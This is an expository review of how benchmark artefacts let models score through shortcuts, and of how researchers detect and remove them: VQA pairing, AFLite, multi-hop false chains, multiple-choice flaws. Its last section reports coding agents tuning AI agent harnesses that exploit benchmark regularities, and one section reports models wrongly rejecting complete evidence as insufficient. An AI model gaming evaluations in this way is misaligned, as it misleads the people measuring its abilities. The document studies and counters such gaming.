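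The table shows accuracy in 2016 for a question-only model, which is a partial-input baseline, and for MCB, which won that year's VQA competition.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2 | 60.4 |
| Original | Paired | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| Paired, similar size to the original | Paired | 41.5 | 56.1 |
| Paired, full size | Paired | 43.0 | 59.1 |

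Both models lost 6 to 7 points when only the test data changed, so MCB had been relying on predictable answers too. Training on a similar amount of paired data then raised MCB's score by 1.9 points but barely raised the question-only model's. MCB's lead grew from 12.2 points on the original data to 14.6 after this training, and to 16.1 with the full training set, which is about twice as large. The pictures therefore mattered more than before, but the question-only model still reached 43% without them.

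The pairs also allow a more direct test. After training on the original data, HieCoAtt, another model from 2016, gave the same answer for both pictures in 59.9% of pairs. After training on paired data, it did so in 49.4% of pairs and got both answers right in only 17.7%, up from 13.5%.

### Test answers that contradict the training answers

In VQA v2, the training and test data have similar answer patterns, so a model can still gain by learning the common answers. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) changed this without collecting new data. They pooled the training and validation items, grouped them by the question's opening words and its answer, and put each group entirely into either the new training set or the new test set. If "white" is an answer to "What color is the" questions in training, it is not the answer to any such question in the test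 set. They made one version from each VQA dataset and called them VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

On the version of VQA-CP made from VQA v2, the question-only model's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 16.0% and MCB's from 59.7% to 36.3%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute such drops to reliance on common training answers. But some of that reliance may be reasonable. If a picture is too dark to show an object's colour, the usual colour is a sensible guess, but VQA-CP penalises it.

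The new split also created an artefact. Answers common in training are rare in the test, and vice versa, so a model can do well by preferring answers that were rare in training. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a program that ignores the picture and reads only the question's opening words. It picks an answer at random, with a probability inversely proportional to how common that answer was in training. If 90 of 100 training questions of some type had the answer "yes" and 10 had "no", the program answers "no" 90% of the time.

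This program scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on questions about numbers, compared with 72.8% and 31.1% for the best published methods in the comparison. It got almost none of the other questions right, but its overall accuracy was 31.8%, not far below MCB's 36.3%.

Teney and colleagues found that many published methods also exploited the reversal, by design or by accident. Most had used the test set to choose their settings, which favours any setting that reverses the training answers. The usual check on ordinary data didn't reveal the problem because researchers first retrained their models on VQA v2, where answers are more balanced and reversing them does less harm. Teney and colleagues instead tested on 8,000 items held out from VQA-CP's training data, where the random program's yes/no accuracy fell to 55.4%. They recommend testing the same trained model on both held-out training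 data and the test set.

### Filtering out predictable items

Researchers must already know the cue to pair or re-split a dataset. AFLite is a filtering algorithm for finding artefacts that nobody has identified. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied it to SNLI as follows.

1. Train RoBERTa on a random 10% of the training items and set those items aside. Use the trained model to convert each remaining sentence pair into a list of numbers.
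2. Split the remaining items at random into two parts. Train a simple linear classifier on the numbers from one part, and have it predict the labels in the other.
3. Repeat this with many random splits.
4. Score each item by the share of these predictions that were right. If 20 classifiers predicted an item's label without training on it and 19 were right, its score is 0.95.
5. Remove a batch of the items with the highest scores, as long as they are above a chosen threshold.
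6. Return to step 2, because removing some items changes how predictable the others are. Stop when too few items are above the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

Filtering reduced the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000. The table compares accuracy on the original and filtered data. The middle column shows the effect of randomly cutting the training set to the same size.

| | Original SNLI | Random subset for training | Filtered SNLI |
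|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

Repeating the filtering was important. When Le Bras and colleagues instead used a single model to remove the same number of items in one pass, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%.

The partial-input score fell by 23.5 points, but the score with both sentences fell by 30. AFLite's classifiers use information from both sentences, so the filter removes items that are easy for RoBERTa whether or not a shortcut makes them easy. People also scored 10 points lower on the filtered data, which suggests that it has a larger share of ambiguous or wrongly labelled items. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy examples. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that a filter can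 remove all the examples that test a skill the task requires, just because the filtering model already performs well on them.

Tests on other data give better evidence that AFLite removes artefacts. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered set of 182,000 items and tested it on the pairs in HANS where the second sentence does not follow from the first. HANS is designed to catch models that judge sentence pairs by shared words and phrases. The model scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5% on the three parts of the test, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI.

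Filtering the training data can also discard too much. An image classifier trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4% on a set of unusually difficult photographs, compared with 8.5% after training on a random 40% and 20.6% after training on the full dataset.

### A filter depends on the model behind it

On SNLI, the choice of model used to filter out easy items also affects comparisons between models. RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points on the original data, 4.2 points when the filter used the older model ESIM, 5.6 when it used RoBERTa, and 9.6 when it used BERT.

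*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports the same problem on other datasets. The ranking of models changed depending on which model was used to filter the test, and the filtered test could be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter.

Current model families differ in this way too. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) cites a comparison of models descended from Llama and Qwen. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the items behaved very differently for the two families, even among models with the same total score. A filter based on a Qwen model could therefore change how Qwen and Llama models compare without removing any shortcut.

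Filtered benchmarks also become easier as models improve. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) lists several that models largely solved within a year or two. Scores rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSWAG and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande. Schwartz and Stanovsky attribute these gains to larger models finding subtler artefacts, much as retrained models found new shortcuts in MuSiQue after it was filtered. But the scores alone can't rule out that the models also became better at the tasks.

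### Do balanced data hide shortcuts?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing, which for them includes both adding and filtering items, can't remove every artefact without removing what a model needs to learn. In their example, the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the two-word phrases, and it will then misread "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". If the phrases were balanced too, "not good" would be positive as often as negative, and the model would have nothing to learn.

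Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some regularities are useful knowledge. The best answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" depends on the year, but if the question doesn't mention one, the current president is a reasonable default. They still accept that balancing can remove some artefacts and help models generalise.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, also argue that balancing training data leaves subtle artefacts in place and makes it harder to tell how a model handles them. In *DPA* (2024), for example, researchers balanced a set of photographs for the attributes they had labelled, then planted a one-pixel cue. The trained classifier was more accurate on test pictures with the pixel than on the same pictures without it.

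Reif and Schwartz propose training on items where a cue works and testing on items where it fails. One of their sorting methods uses a model to group similar items, then finds the most common label in each group. Items with that label go into the training set, and test items with any other label form the new test.

A 2023 study tried this with RoBERTa-large. On MultiNLI, the model scored 50.5% on the new test, compared with 71.9% after training on a random set of the same size. On QQP, where a model decides whether two questions are duplicates, it scored 31.3%, compared with 71.8%. Accuracy on the original test sets, averaged over three ways of sorting the items, fell by only 2 to 3 points, so those tests would have given little sign of the problem.

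But this design can have the same flaw as VQA-CP. QQP has only two labels, so every item in the new test has the opposite label from most of its group. If the model that scored 31.3% reversed all its answers, it would score 68.7%, close to the 73.5% it reached after training on all the data. Reif and Schwartz also report accuracy on the original test set, which would expose a model that did this.

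*FortisAVQA and MAVEN* (2025) describes a more recent benchmark for questions about video and sound. This benchmark also leaves the bias in its training data and changes the test. Its designers considered completely clean training data too hard to obtain.

Balancing also has good evidence in its favour, some of it from Reif and Schwartz. When they put back 20% of the training items on which the cue fails, the model recovered about half of the performance it had lost, so a small number of counterexamples helped a lot, although further ones helped less. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports good results from simply cutting every combination of cue and label down to the size of the smallest.

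How much rebalancing or filtering helps depends on the cue. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label, as "horror" usually is in a film review, from features that are needed to determine the label but don't settle it alone, such as "not". Balancing can teach a model to ignore "horror", but the model must learn how "not" changes the meaning of other words, which takes more examples or a larger model. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, also find that balancing often fails to remove only the unwanted dependence, and they recommend first working out what causes what in the task.

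Balancing a dataset by deleting examples can also hurt performance. *When More is Less* (2023) examines combinations of medical datasets from different hospitals, where a model can predict the disease from signs of which hospital the data came from. Adding the second dataset had improved performance in 61 cases. Balancing the combined data made performance worse in 26 of these, probably because it discarded data. Balancing helped more consistently when the amount of data was held fixed.

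The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Reif and Schwartz don't recommend collecting biased data on purpose, and they want their splits to supplement a benchmark's main training and test sets. A developer can train on balanced data to get a better model and still use a biased split to test whether a training method can handle bias.

### Training on the test set to find artefacts

Many current benchmarks have only a test set, so designers have no training data to search for artefacts. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers search the test items themselves before releasing them, and describe how to do this for visual benchmarks.

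1. Divide the test items at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Fine-tune a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Have it answer the questions in the fifth fold, without any pictures.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the fifth once, so that every item has a score from a model that didn't train on it.
5. Subtract the score that the same model got before fine-tuning.

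The last step separates what the model learned from the other test items from what it already knew.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use template-based questions about objects and space. In VSI-Bench, "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions. In CV-Bench, 64 questions ask whether books are closer than another object, and the books are closer in 60 of them.

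MMMU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and fine-tuning on its test items taught the model almost nothing. But GPT-4o still got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without the pictures, which Brown and colleagues attribute mostly to knowledge from its earlier training. An ordinary test without pictures detects this problem, whereas the fine-tuning test measures what a model can learn from the test items themselves.

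### What happened when the designers revised VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues then removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. They chose which to remove using hand-written rules for each question type, based on patterns in the answers rather than directly on the item scores. One rule covered questions about an object's size. Nearly all dishwashers, for example, are about 90 cm in their longest dimension, so a model can answer a question about a dishwasher's size without watching the video.

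They tested LLaVA-Video-7B before and after fine-tuning it on 10,000 questions made from the same templates.

| LLaVA-Video-7B | Original, with video | Original, without video | Revised, with video | Revised, without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |

On the original benchmark, fine-tuning raised the score by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent progress didn't depend on the video. On the revised benchmark, the gains were 17.4 points with video and 11.7 points without it.

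The revision mattered most for models that had learned the shortcut. For the fine-tuned model, it widened the gap between the two scores from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average. The gap hardly changed for the model before fine-tuning, and across seven models it widened most for the two that had scored highest without video before the revision.

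Automatic removal was less effective. Brown and colleagues repeatedly removed the questions with the highest item scores, using a faster version of the test that relies on hand-chosen features instead of a language model. When they removed 54% of the questions, working within each question type, the gap reached 14.1 to 14.7 points. Removing about a fifth without separating all the types left the gap at 12.4 points. On MMMU, where there was little to remove, automatic removal did no better than chance.

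The scores also depend on the model that produces them. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, only about 60% of the 1,000 highest-scoring questions stayed in the top 1,000.

### When the shortcut only moves

The table gives the partial-input score divided by the full model's score. As with DiRe scores, this ratio helps distinguish a weaker shortcut from a harder benchmark.

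| Change to the benchmark | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing pictures (VQA to VQA v2, MCB) | 80% | 73% |
| Re-splitting (VQA v2 to VQA-CP, MCB) | 72% | 44% |
| AFLite (SNLI, RoBERTa) | 78% | 77% |
| Hand-written rules (VSI-Bench, fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B) | 78% | 66% |

AFLite looks worst here partly because random guessing on SNLI gets about a third of the labels right. If we count only the accuracy above one third, the ratio fell from 65% to 52%.

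Re-splitting looks best, but its 44% covers only the old shortcut. The random program that reverses the training answers gets 88% of MCB's score without using the pictures. Pairing is less vulnerable to this problem because when both answers to a question are equally common, a model gains nothing by following the cue or going against it.

A model may also switch to a different cue. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two cues in each of six artificial tasks and trained BERT to avoid the first. One of their methods gave less weight to training examples that could be solved using the first cue. In a task about synonyms and antonyms, the share of predictions that matched the first cue fell from 90% to 49%, where 50% means no influence. The share that matched the second rose from 75% to almost 100%, and accuracy on items with neither cue stayed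 at about 67%. This method increased reliance on the second cue in all six tasks. Filtering could have the same effect, since removing an example is like giving it no weight.

Pairing and filtering are most likely to reduce a cue's measured effect when the cue is irrelevant to the answer, guessing the opposite doesn't help on the remaining items, and no other cue is easier to learn than the task. Designers can check for some of these problems by running the diagnostic again on the changed benchmark. Brown and colleagues recommend this but have not yet done it for the revised VSI-Bench. Their rules for revising it were based partly on how close an object's size was to the average for its kind, so a model might now score higher by avoiding the average.

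## What changes for language models never trained on the benchmark?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a model on a benchmark's training set and then tested it on items of the same kind, so the model could learn any artefact the two sets shared. Researchers usually test current language models without this training, giving them at most a few worked examples in the prompt. An evaluator can still rewrite the test or add adversarial examples to it, but can seldom change the data the model learned from.

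Not training on the benchmark removes some shortcuts. Bhuiya and colleagues cite DROP, where "2" is the right answer to most questions that start with "How many". A model fine-tuned on DROP can learn to favor "2", but there is no reason to expect this of a model that has never seen the training set. Designers can look for such patterns by fine-tuning a model on part of the test set, as Brown and colleagues did. Other shortcuts work without any training on the dataset. If only one of ten paragraphs mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, a model can find that paragraph by matching words from the question.

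### Leaked items and remembered facts

It is also hard to be sure that a model has never seen a benchmark. *BenchMarker* searched the web for items from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found 47% of those in TruthfulQA and 45% of those in MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. But an item on the web may not have been in a model's training data, and the search agreed with human searchers only 71% of the time.

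Leakage did not consistently raise scores. Ten language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 85% on the MMLU items found online and 75% on the others. But on eight of the 12 benchmarks, the models did slightly worse on the items found online. Averaged over all 12, they scored 78% on the items found online and 76% on the others.

A model may also have learned the facts without having seen the question. Yun and colleagues show a model that, without being given any text to read, correctly names the founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF*. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how this happens inside a model. Some models link the first entity in a question directly to the final answer, without representing the entity in between. On the Schmeichel question, such a model would go straight from Kasper to "World's Best Goalkeeper".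 In one experiment the survey covers, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed these direct links.

Adding a false paragraph can't reliably block this shortcut, because the model can answer without the context. A sufficiency test can block it, as can replacing the facts with invented ones.

### AddDoc and the DiRe probe on large language models

In 2024, Bhuiya and colleagues ran the older tests on language models that had not been fine-tuned on HotpotQA. They gave three models 2,000 items containing AddDoc's false paragraphs, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and scored the answers by F1.

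| Model | Original items | With AddDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 50.3 | 51.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.9 | 54.6 |

The large drops that Jiang and Bansal found in 2019 did not recur. Bhuiya and colleagues infer that these models rely on subtler cues than word matching. But the models may instead have detected oddities in AddDoc's copies or memorized the true answers, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Bhuiya and colleagues also warn that a test that fails to lower a score does not show that a model can reason.

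The DiRe result carried over better to these models. Llama-2-13B scored 44.2 F1 on the probe and 68.7 on a different set of complete items, so HotpotQA's weak distractors still seem to help models that were not trained on it. But no control tested the model without any context, so some of the 44.2 may come from memorized facts.

A third test divided 1,000 questions into their two steps. Llama-2-13B answered 52% of the full questions correctly, but for about a fifth of those it got at least one of the separate steps wrong. Bhuiya and colleagues treat these cases as signs of a shortcut and cite a share of close to half for earlier fine-tuned models. More often, on 25% of all the questions, Llama-2-13B got both steps right but the full question wrong.

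### Plausible false chains

Bhuiya and colleagues replaced AddDoc's isolated paragraphs with pairs that form a complete false chain. One HotpotQA question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games.

1. Split the question into two steps: which arena hosted the home games, and how many people it seats.
2. Find a detail that can change without making the question meaningless, here the word "home".
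3. Replace it. A language model suggests "playoff", and automatic checks confirm that the new word is plausible but different enough. For names, GPT-4 invents a new one of the same type.
4. Have GPT-4 write a paragraph for each step of the changed question. One places the team's playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the other gives that arena 4,500 seats.
5. Put the two paragraphs in place of two distractors.

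The answer to the original question is still 3,677, the number of seats in the Androscoggin Bank Colisée. A model that overlooks the word "home" can follow the false chain to the end and answer 4,500.

The table shows F1 before and after adding four false paragraphs. Longformer is an older type of model that Bhuiya and colleagues fine-tuned on HotpotQA for comparison.

| Model | Original | Four false paragraphs | Relative fall |
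|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 40.9 | 26.1 | 36% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.7 | 43.4 | 37% |
| Llama-2-70B | 72.7 | 51.3 | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.5 | 43.1 | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 77.0 | 15% |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | 85.1 | 50.7 | 40% |

The largest fall Bhuiya and colleagues report, 45%, is for GPT-3.5. The relative fall for GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, was a third as large, though they tested it on only 250 examples.

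Connecting the false paragraphs into a chain explains only part of the drop in scores. When the paragraphs came from different chains and so didn't connect, scores still fell by 7 to 25 points across the four language models other than GPT-4. Connected paragraphs lowered scores further for three of the four, but slightly less for GPT-3.5. Even false paragraphs about the second step alone, the closest equivalent to AddDoc, lowered scores by 8 to 16 points. AddDoc's failure on these models therefore can't be due only to its lack of a connected chain. Paragraphs that a language model writes around a small detail of the question are probably also more convincing than copies with a few words swapped.

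Bhuiya and colleagues conclude from a study with five people that the false paragraphs don't trouble human readers, but the evidence is weak. The participants saw just the relevant sentences and chose from four or five options, yet they averaged only 70.6% correct on 49 questions. They did not answer the same questions without the false sentences, so we can't tell whether those sentences confused them.

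### Invented facts and newer models

Yun and colleagues ran a similar test on models from 2025. Their benchmark, CRiT-QA, is also meant to keep models from relying on remembered facts. A language model replaces every intermediate and final answer in a *MuSiQue* question with an invented one and rewrites the supporting paragraphs to match. It then adds the false chains. The table gives EM after each successive change.

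| Context | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| True supporting paragraphs | 35.0 | 59.1 |
| Paragraphs with invented facts | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| Invented facts and false chains | 19.3 | 47.7 |
| Invented answers, no context | 0 | 0 |

The invented facts lowered both models' scores more than the false chains did. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8.2 points to the invented facts and another 3.1 to the false chains. (Its score on the full benchmark is 44.3 in the paper's main results, which would raise the loss from the false chains to 6.6 points.) So false chains still mislead a strong model from 2025, but they had a modest effect in this test.

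The 8.2 points are harder to interpret. Gemini may have relied on memory for some of the original questions. It may also have read the invented paragraphs correctly but answered with the real fact, or the rewriting may have introduced mistakes. The zeros in the last row don't distinguish between these explanations, because no model could guess an invented name. Asking the original questions without any context would be a better control, because it would show how many a model could answer from memory.

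Models from 2026 still have trouble combining facts they know. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and others on 967 four-step questions with no supporting text. To answer one question, a model must identify who wrote the play *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), identify his country of citizenship (Ireland), count the ways to choose three people from seven (35), and name the political party founded there that many years before 1968 (Fine Gael, in 1933).

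When models answered directly, they got only about 60% of the full questions right even where they had answered all four steps correctly when asked separately. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Reasoning in writing before answering raised accuracy on these questions by 21.9 points, but it made almost no difference where a model had three of the steps wrong. The inconsistency that Bhuiya and colleagues saw in Llama-2-13B therefore persists, but much of it depends on whether a model can write out its steps.

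### Can models tell when evidence is missing?

The sufficiency test depends on a model's ability to recognise an incomplete context. In *IterCOMP*, Yun and Kim (2026) tested this ability without fine-tuning on 1,200 questions from *MuSiQue*. They gave each model the answers to either all of a question's steps or only the earlier ones, and asked whether these were enough to answer the question. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

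| Model | Complete evidence | Incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 87.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.6 | 88.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 97.8 |

GPT-4o appears very good at spotting missing evidence, but it also rejects a quarter of the complete sets. All four models are biased towards answering "not enough", and the bias grows with the number of reasoning steps. On four-step questions, GPT-4o recognised 99.5% of the incomplete sets but only 67.8% of the complete ones. The grouped metric of Trivedi and colleagues remains useful because a score on incomplete sets alone would hide this bias. If each question had one complete and one incomplete version, GPT-4o would get both right about 72% to 74% of the time.

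These are older models, and the task is easier than the one on HotpotQA because the evidence contains no distractors and the incomplete version always lacks the last step. On the question about the Cold War and India's independence, this would mean removing only India's date. A model could pass by checking whether the final fact is present, without connecting it to anything. ChainCheck is stricter in this respect because it breaks a link and keeps both passages.

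Models do much worse when nobody asks them whether a question is answerable. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 multi-step questions that have no proper answer because of a false premise, an unknown fact or a missing detail. The study tested ten models on these questions, with access to Wikipedia search but no instruction about declining. The best, Qwen3.5-397B, declined or asked for clarification for the right reason 42.9% of the time, compared with 26.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.2% for GPT-5.4.

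All ten models did best when the defect was in the last step. Qwen3.5-397B handled 55.4% of those questions correctly, but only about 30% when the defect came earlier and the later steps still looked answerable. This resembles how a model finds a date for India's independence without checking the Cold War.

When models declined, they gave the right reason 85% to 98% of the time. Xie and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is committing to a refusal, not explaining it. But models that decline only when the problem is obvious would produce the same pattern. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the models may score higher with it on. In this test the defect is in the question itself, whereas the HotpotQA transformation removes evidence for a sound question, so the two kinds of test may give different results.

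### Missing evidence as training data

Researchers can also use transformed datasets to train a model to recognise missing evidence. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on *MuSiQue*, including the unanswerable versions of its questions, for which the correct response is "I don't know". They then tested the models on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where they had made some questions unanswerable by removing one supporting document.

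The reward depends on how the model did before this training. Let x be the share of questions it got right and y the share it got wrong. The rest are answerable questions that it declined.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, or "I don't know" when evidence is missing | +y |
| "I don't know" when the question is answerable | 0 |
| Any wrong answer | −x |

Suppose a model knows that a question is answerable and has a probability p of getting it right. Answering earns py − (1 − p)x on average, which is positive only if p exceeds x / (x + y). Before training, Llama-3.1-8B got 54.1% of the *MuSiQue* items right and 32.8% wrong. With those rates, it should answer only if it is at least 62% sure. If the reward were 1 for a correct response and 0 for everything else, any guess would be worthwhile on an answerable question.

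In the second part of the method, a verifier checks each reasoning step against the annotated evidence. When a response earns an above-average reward, only its supported steps receive credit, so training reinforces lucky guesses less. When a response earns a below-average reward, only its unsupported steps receive the penalty.

The table shows the results on HotpotQA with some evidence removed, in percent. "Correct" includes justified refusals, and the remaining responses are unjustified ones.

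| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, correct | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong answer | Qwen2.5-7B, correct | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 33.9 | 72.7 | 19.3 |
| Reward for correct responses only | 76.1 | 22.9 | 84.2 | 14.8 |
| FaithRL | 85.5 | 11.4 | 86.1 | 8.0 |

The simpler reward already produced most of the gain in correct responses for Qwen and more than half of it for Llama. FaithRL's clearest advantage was roughly halving the remaining wrong answers. Unjustified refusals stayed at 3% for Llama and 6% for Qwen, so this reduction did not come from making the models refuse everything.

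The surface classifier of Han and colleagues could usually detect when a document had been removed from a *MuSiQue* item, although Gui and colleagues argue that removing one forces a model to reason because the remaining text is still closely related to the question. The trained models may have learned some of the same cues. Testing on HotpotQA doesn't rule this out, because its unanswerable items also have a document missing. Gui and colleagues also score each item separately, so a model can get credit for one version of a question and fail the other.

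Better evidence comes from mathematics, where there were no deleted documents to detect. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the FaithRL model scored 14.6 points higher than a model trained with the simpler reward. In its correct solutions, 68.3% of the steps agreed with the reference solution, compared with 52.3% for the other model. This suggests that checking individual steps taught the model something more general. But checking steps requires annotated evidence for training, as the original transformation did.

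### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

A model that answers a multiple-choice item without seeing the question may have inferred the question from the options rather than used a shortcut. The *BenchMarker* toolkit therefore flags an item as having a shortcut only if its three models can answer from the options alone and their guess at the missing question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, models could answer 83% of the items without the question, but the toolkit flagged only 6% after excluding items whose question the models had inferred.

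The same ten models did worse on the flagged items than on the rest in 11 of the 12 benchmarks, although one would expect them to do better. They averaged 73% on flagged items and 77% on the rest, and on TruthfulQA they scored 60% and 78%. The exception was SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where they scored 53% on flagged items and 47% on the rest.

The way the toolkit selects items may explain the lower scores. Some correct answers without the question are lucky guesses, which don't make an item easier. Items whose options reveal the question are probably easier than average, and the second condition puts them all in the unflagged group. The labels are also imperfect, since GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 82% of the items in a validation set. The lower scores show that a model's success without the question is a poor guide to how much a shortcut raises its ordinary score,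 but for these reasons they don't show that shortcuts make questions harder.

Removing the items flagged for shortcuts did not change the ranking of the ten models, even though the top two were only 0.4 points apart. Badly written items affected the ranking more. Removing those with two or more writing errors, such as unclear wording or implausible wrong options, moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth.

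Revised benchmarks did not have fewer shortcuts either. To make MMLU harder, MMLU-Pro adds options written by language models and intended to be wrong. Average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%, but the share of items with a shortcut stayed at 12%. Some of the added options are also correct answers. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer is "zero", but one of the added options is "does not change", which means the same thing. The toolkit found more than one correct answer in 22% of MMLU-Pro items, up from 10% in MMLU.

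### Shortcuts in the software around a model

Even if a model was never trained on a benchmark, the software around it can be tuned to that benchmark. This software, called a harness, includes the instructions, memory, search rules and tools that an AI agent works with. Developers now use coding agents to edit a harness repeatedly and keep the changes that raise the benchmark score.

*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut that a harness can pick up. With a task-specific shortcut, the harness might recognise one question and open a document already known to contain the answer. This fails on new tasks, so testing on held-out tasks exposes it. A benchmark-wide shortcut uses a regularity that all the tasks share. In OfficeQA, a benchmark about US Treasury documents, 95.2% of the statements that give a table's units come directly before the table. A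 harness that always looks there will also do well on held-out tasks, but it may fail on documents with a different layout. Testing on the original HotpotQA test set likewise fails to expose benchmark-wide shortcuts.

Their remedy, CHASE, changes how the benchmark presents its tasks while the harness is being tuned.

1. One coding agent edits the harness to raise its score.
2. A second agent looks for a change, such as a different format for search results, that removes as much as possible of the new harness's gain over the initial one.
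3. A program checks that the questions, answers, evidence and scoring rule are still the same.
4. The researchers repeat the comparison on fresh tasks. If the gain shrinks there too, the changed version goes into an archive.
5. Later harnesses must keep nearly all of their gain on every version in the archive.

The method compares gains instead of raw scores because a new format might make the tasks harder for any harness. It also combines the two remedies, because each archived version is a rewritten benchmark that influences later tuning much as adversarial examples influence training.

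Zhu and colleagues built Syn-Ledger, an artificial benchmark whose shortcuts they could remove completely. The table shows accuracy on 208 held-out tasks. HarnessEvolve is an existing tuning method that checks its changes on held-out tasks.

| Harness | With shortcuts | Shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.9 | 15.2 |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| CHASE | 87.2 | 38.3 |

Before any tuning, the initial harness lost 66.7 points when the planted shortcuts were removed. Unless the changed tasks are also harder for other reasons, the model was already using the shortcuts without having trained on them. HarnessEvolve improved on the initial harness by 11.7 points on the released benchmark, but by only 3.0 points without the shortcuts. CHASE gained less on the released benchmark and 23.1 points without the shortcuts. CHASE limits only the reliance on shortcuts that tuning adds, and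 its harness still lost 48.9 points when they were removed.

The evidence from real benchmarks is weaker. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, reformatting the tasks and tool outputs cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 points to 3.8 and CHASE's from 11.4 to 10.5. But with 21 tasks and five attempts at each, HarnessEvolve's loss is five attempts out of 105. On OfficeQA, the two methods were within a point of each other on both the released benchmark and the least favourable version in the archive.

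The archive also covers only the regularities that the second agent has found. Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on how much of a harness's gain can still come from shortcuts, but the proof assumes that the archived changes, applied together, would remove every shortcut. The researchers know what the shortcuts are in Syn-Ledger, but they cannot confirm that assumption on a real benchmark.
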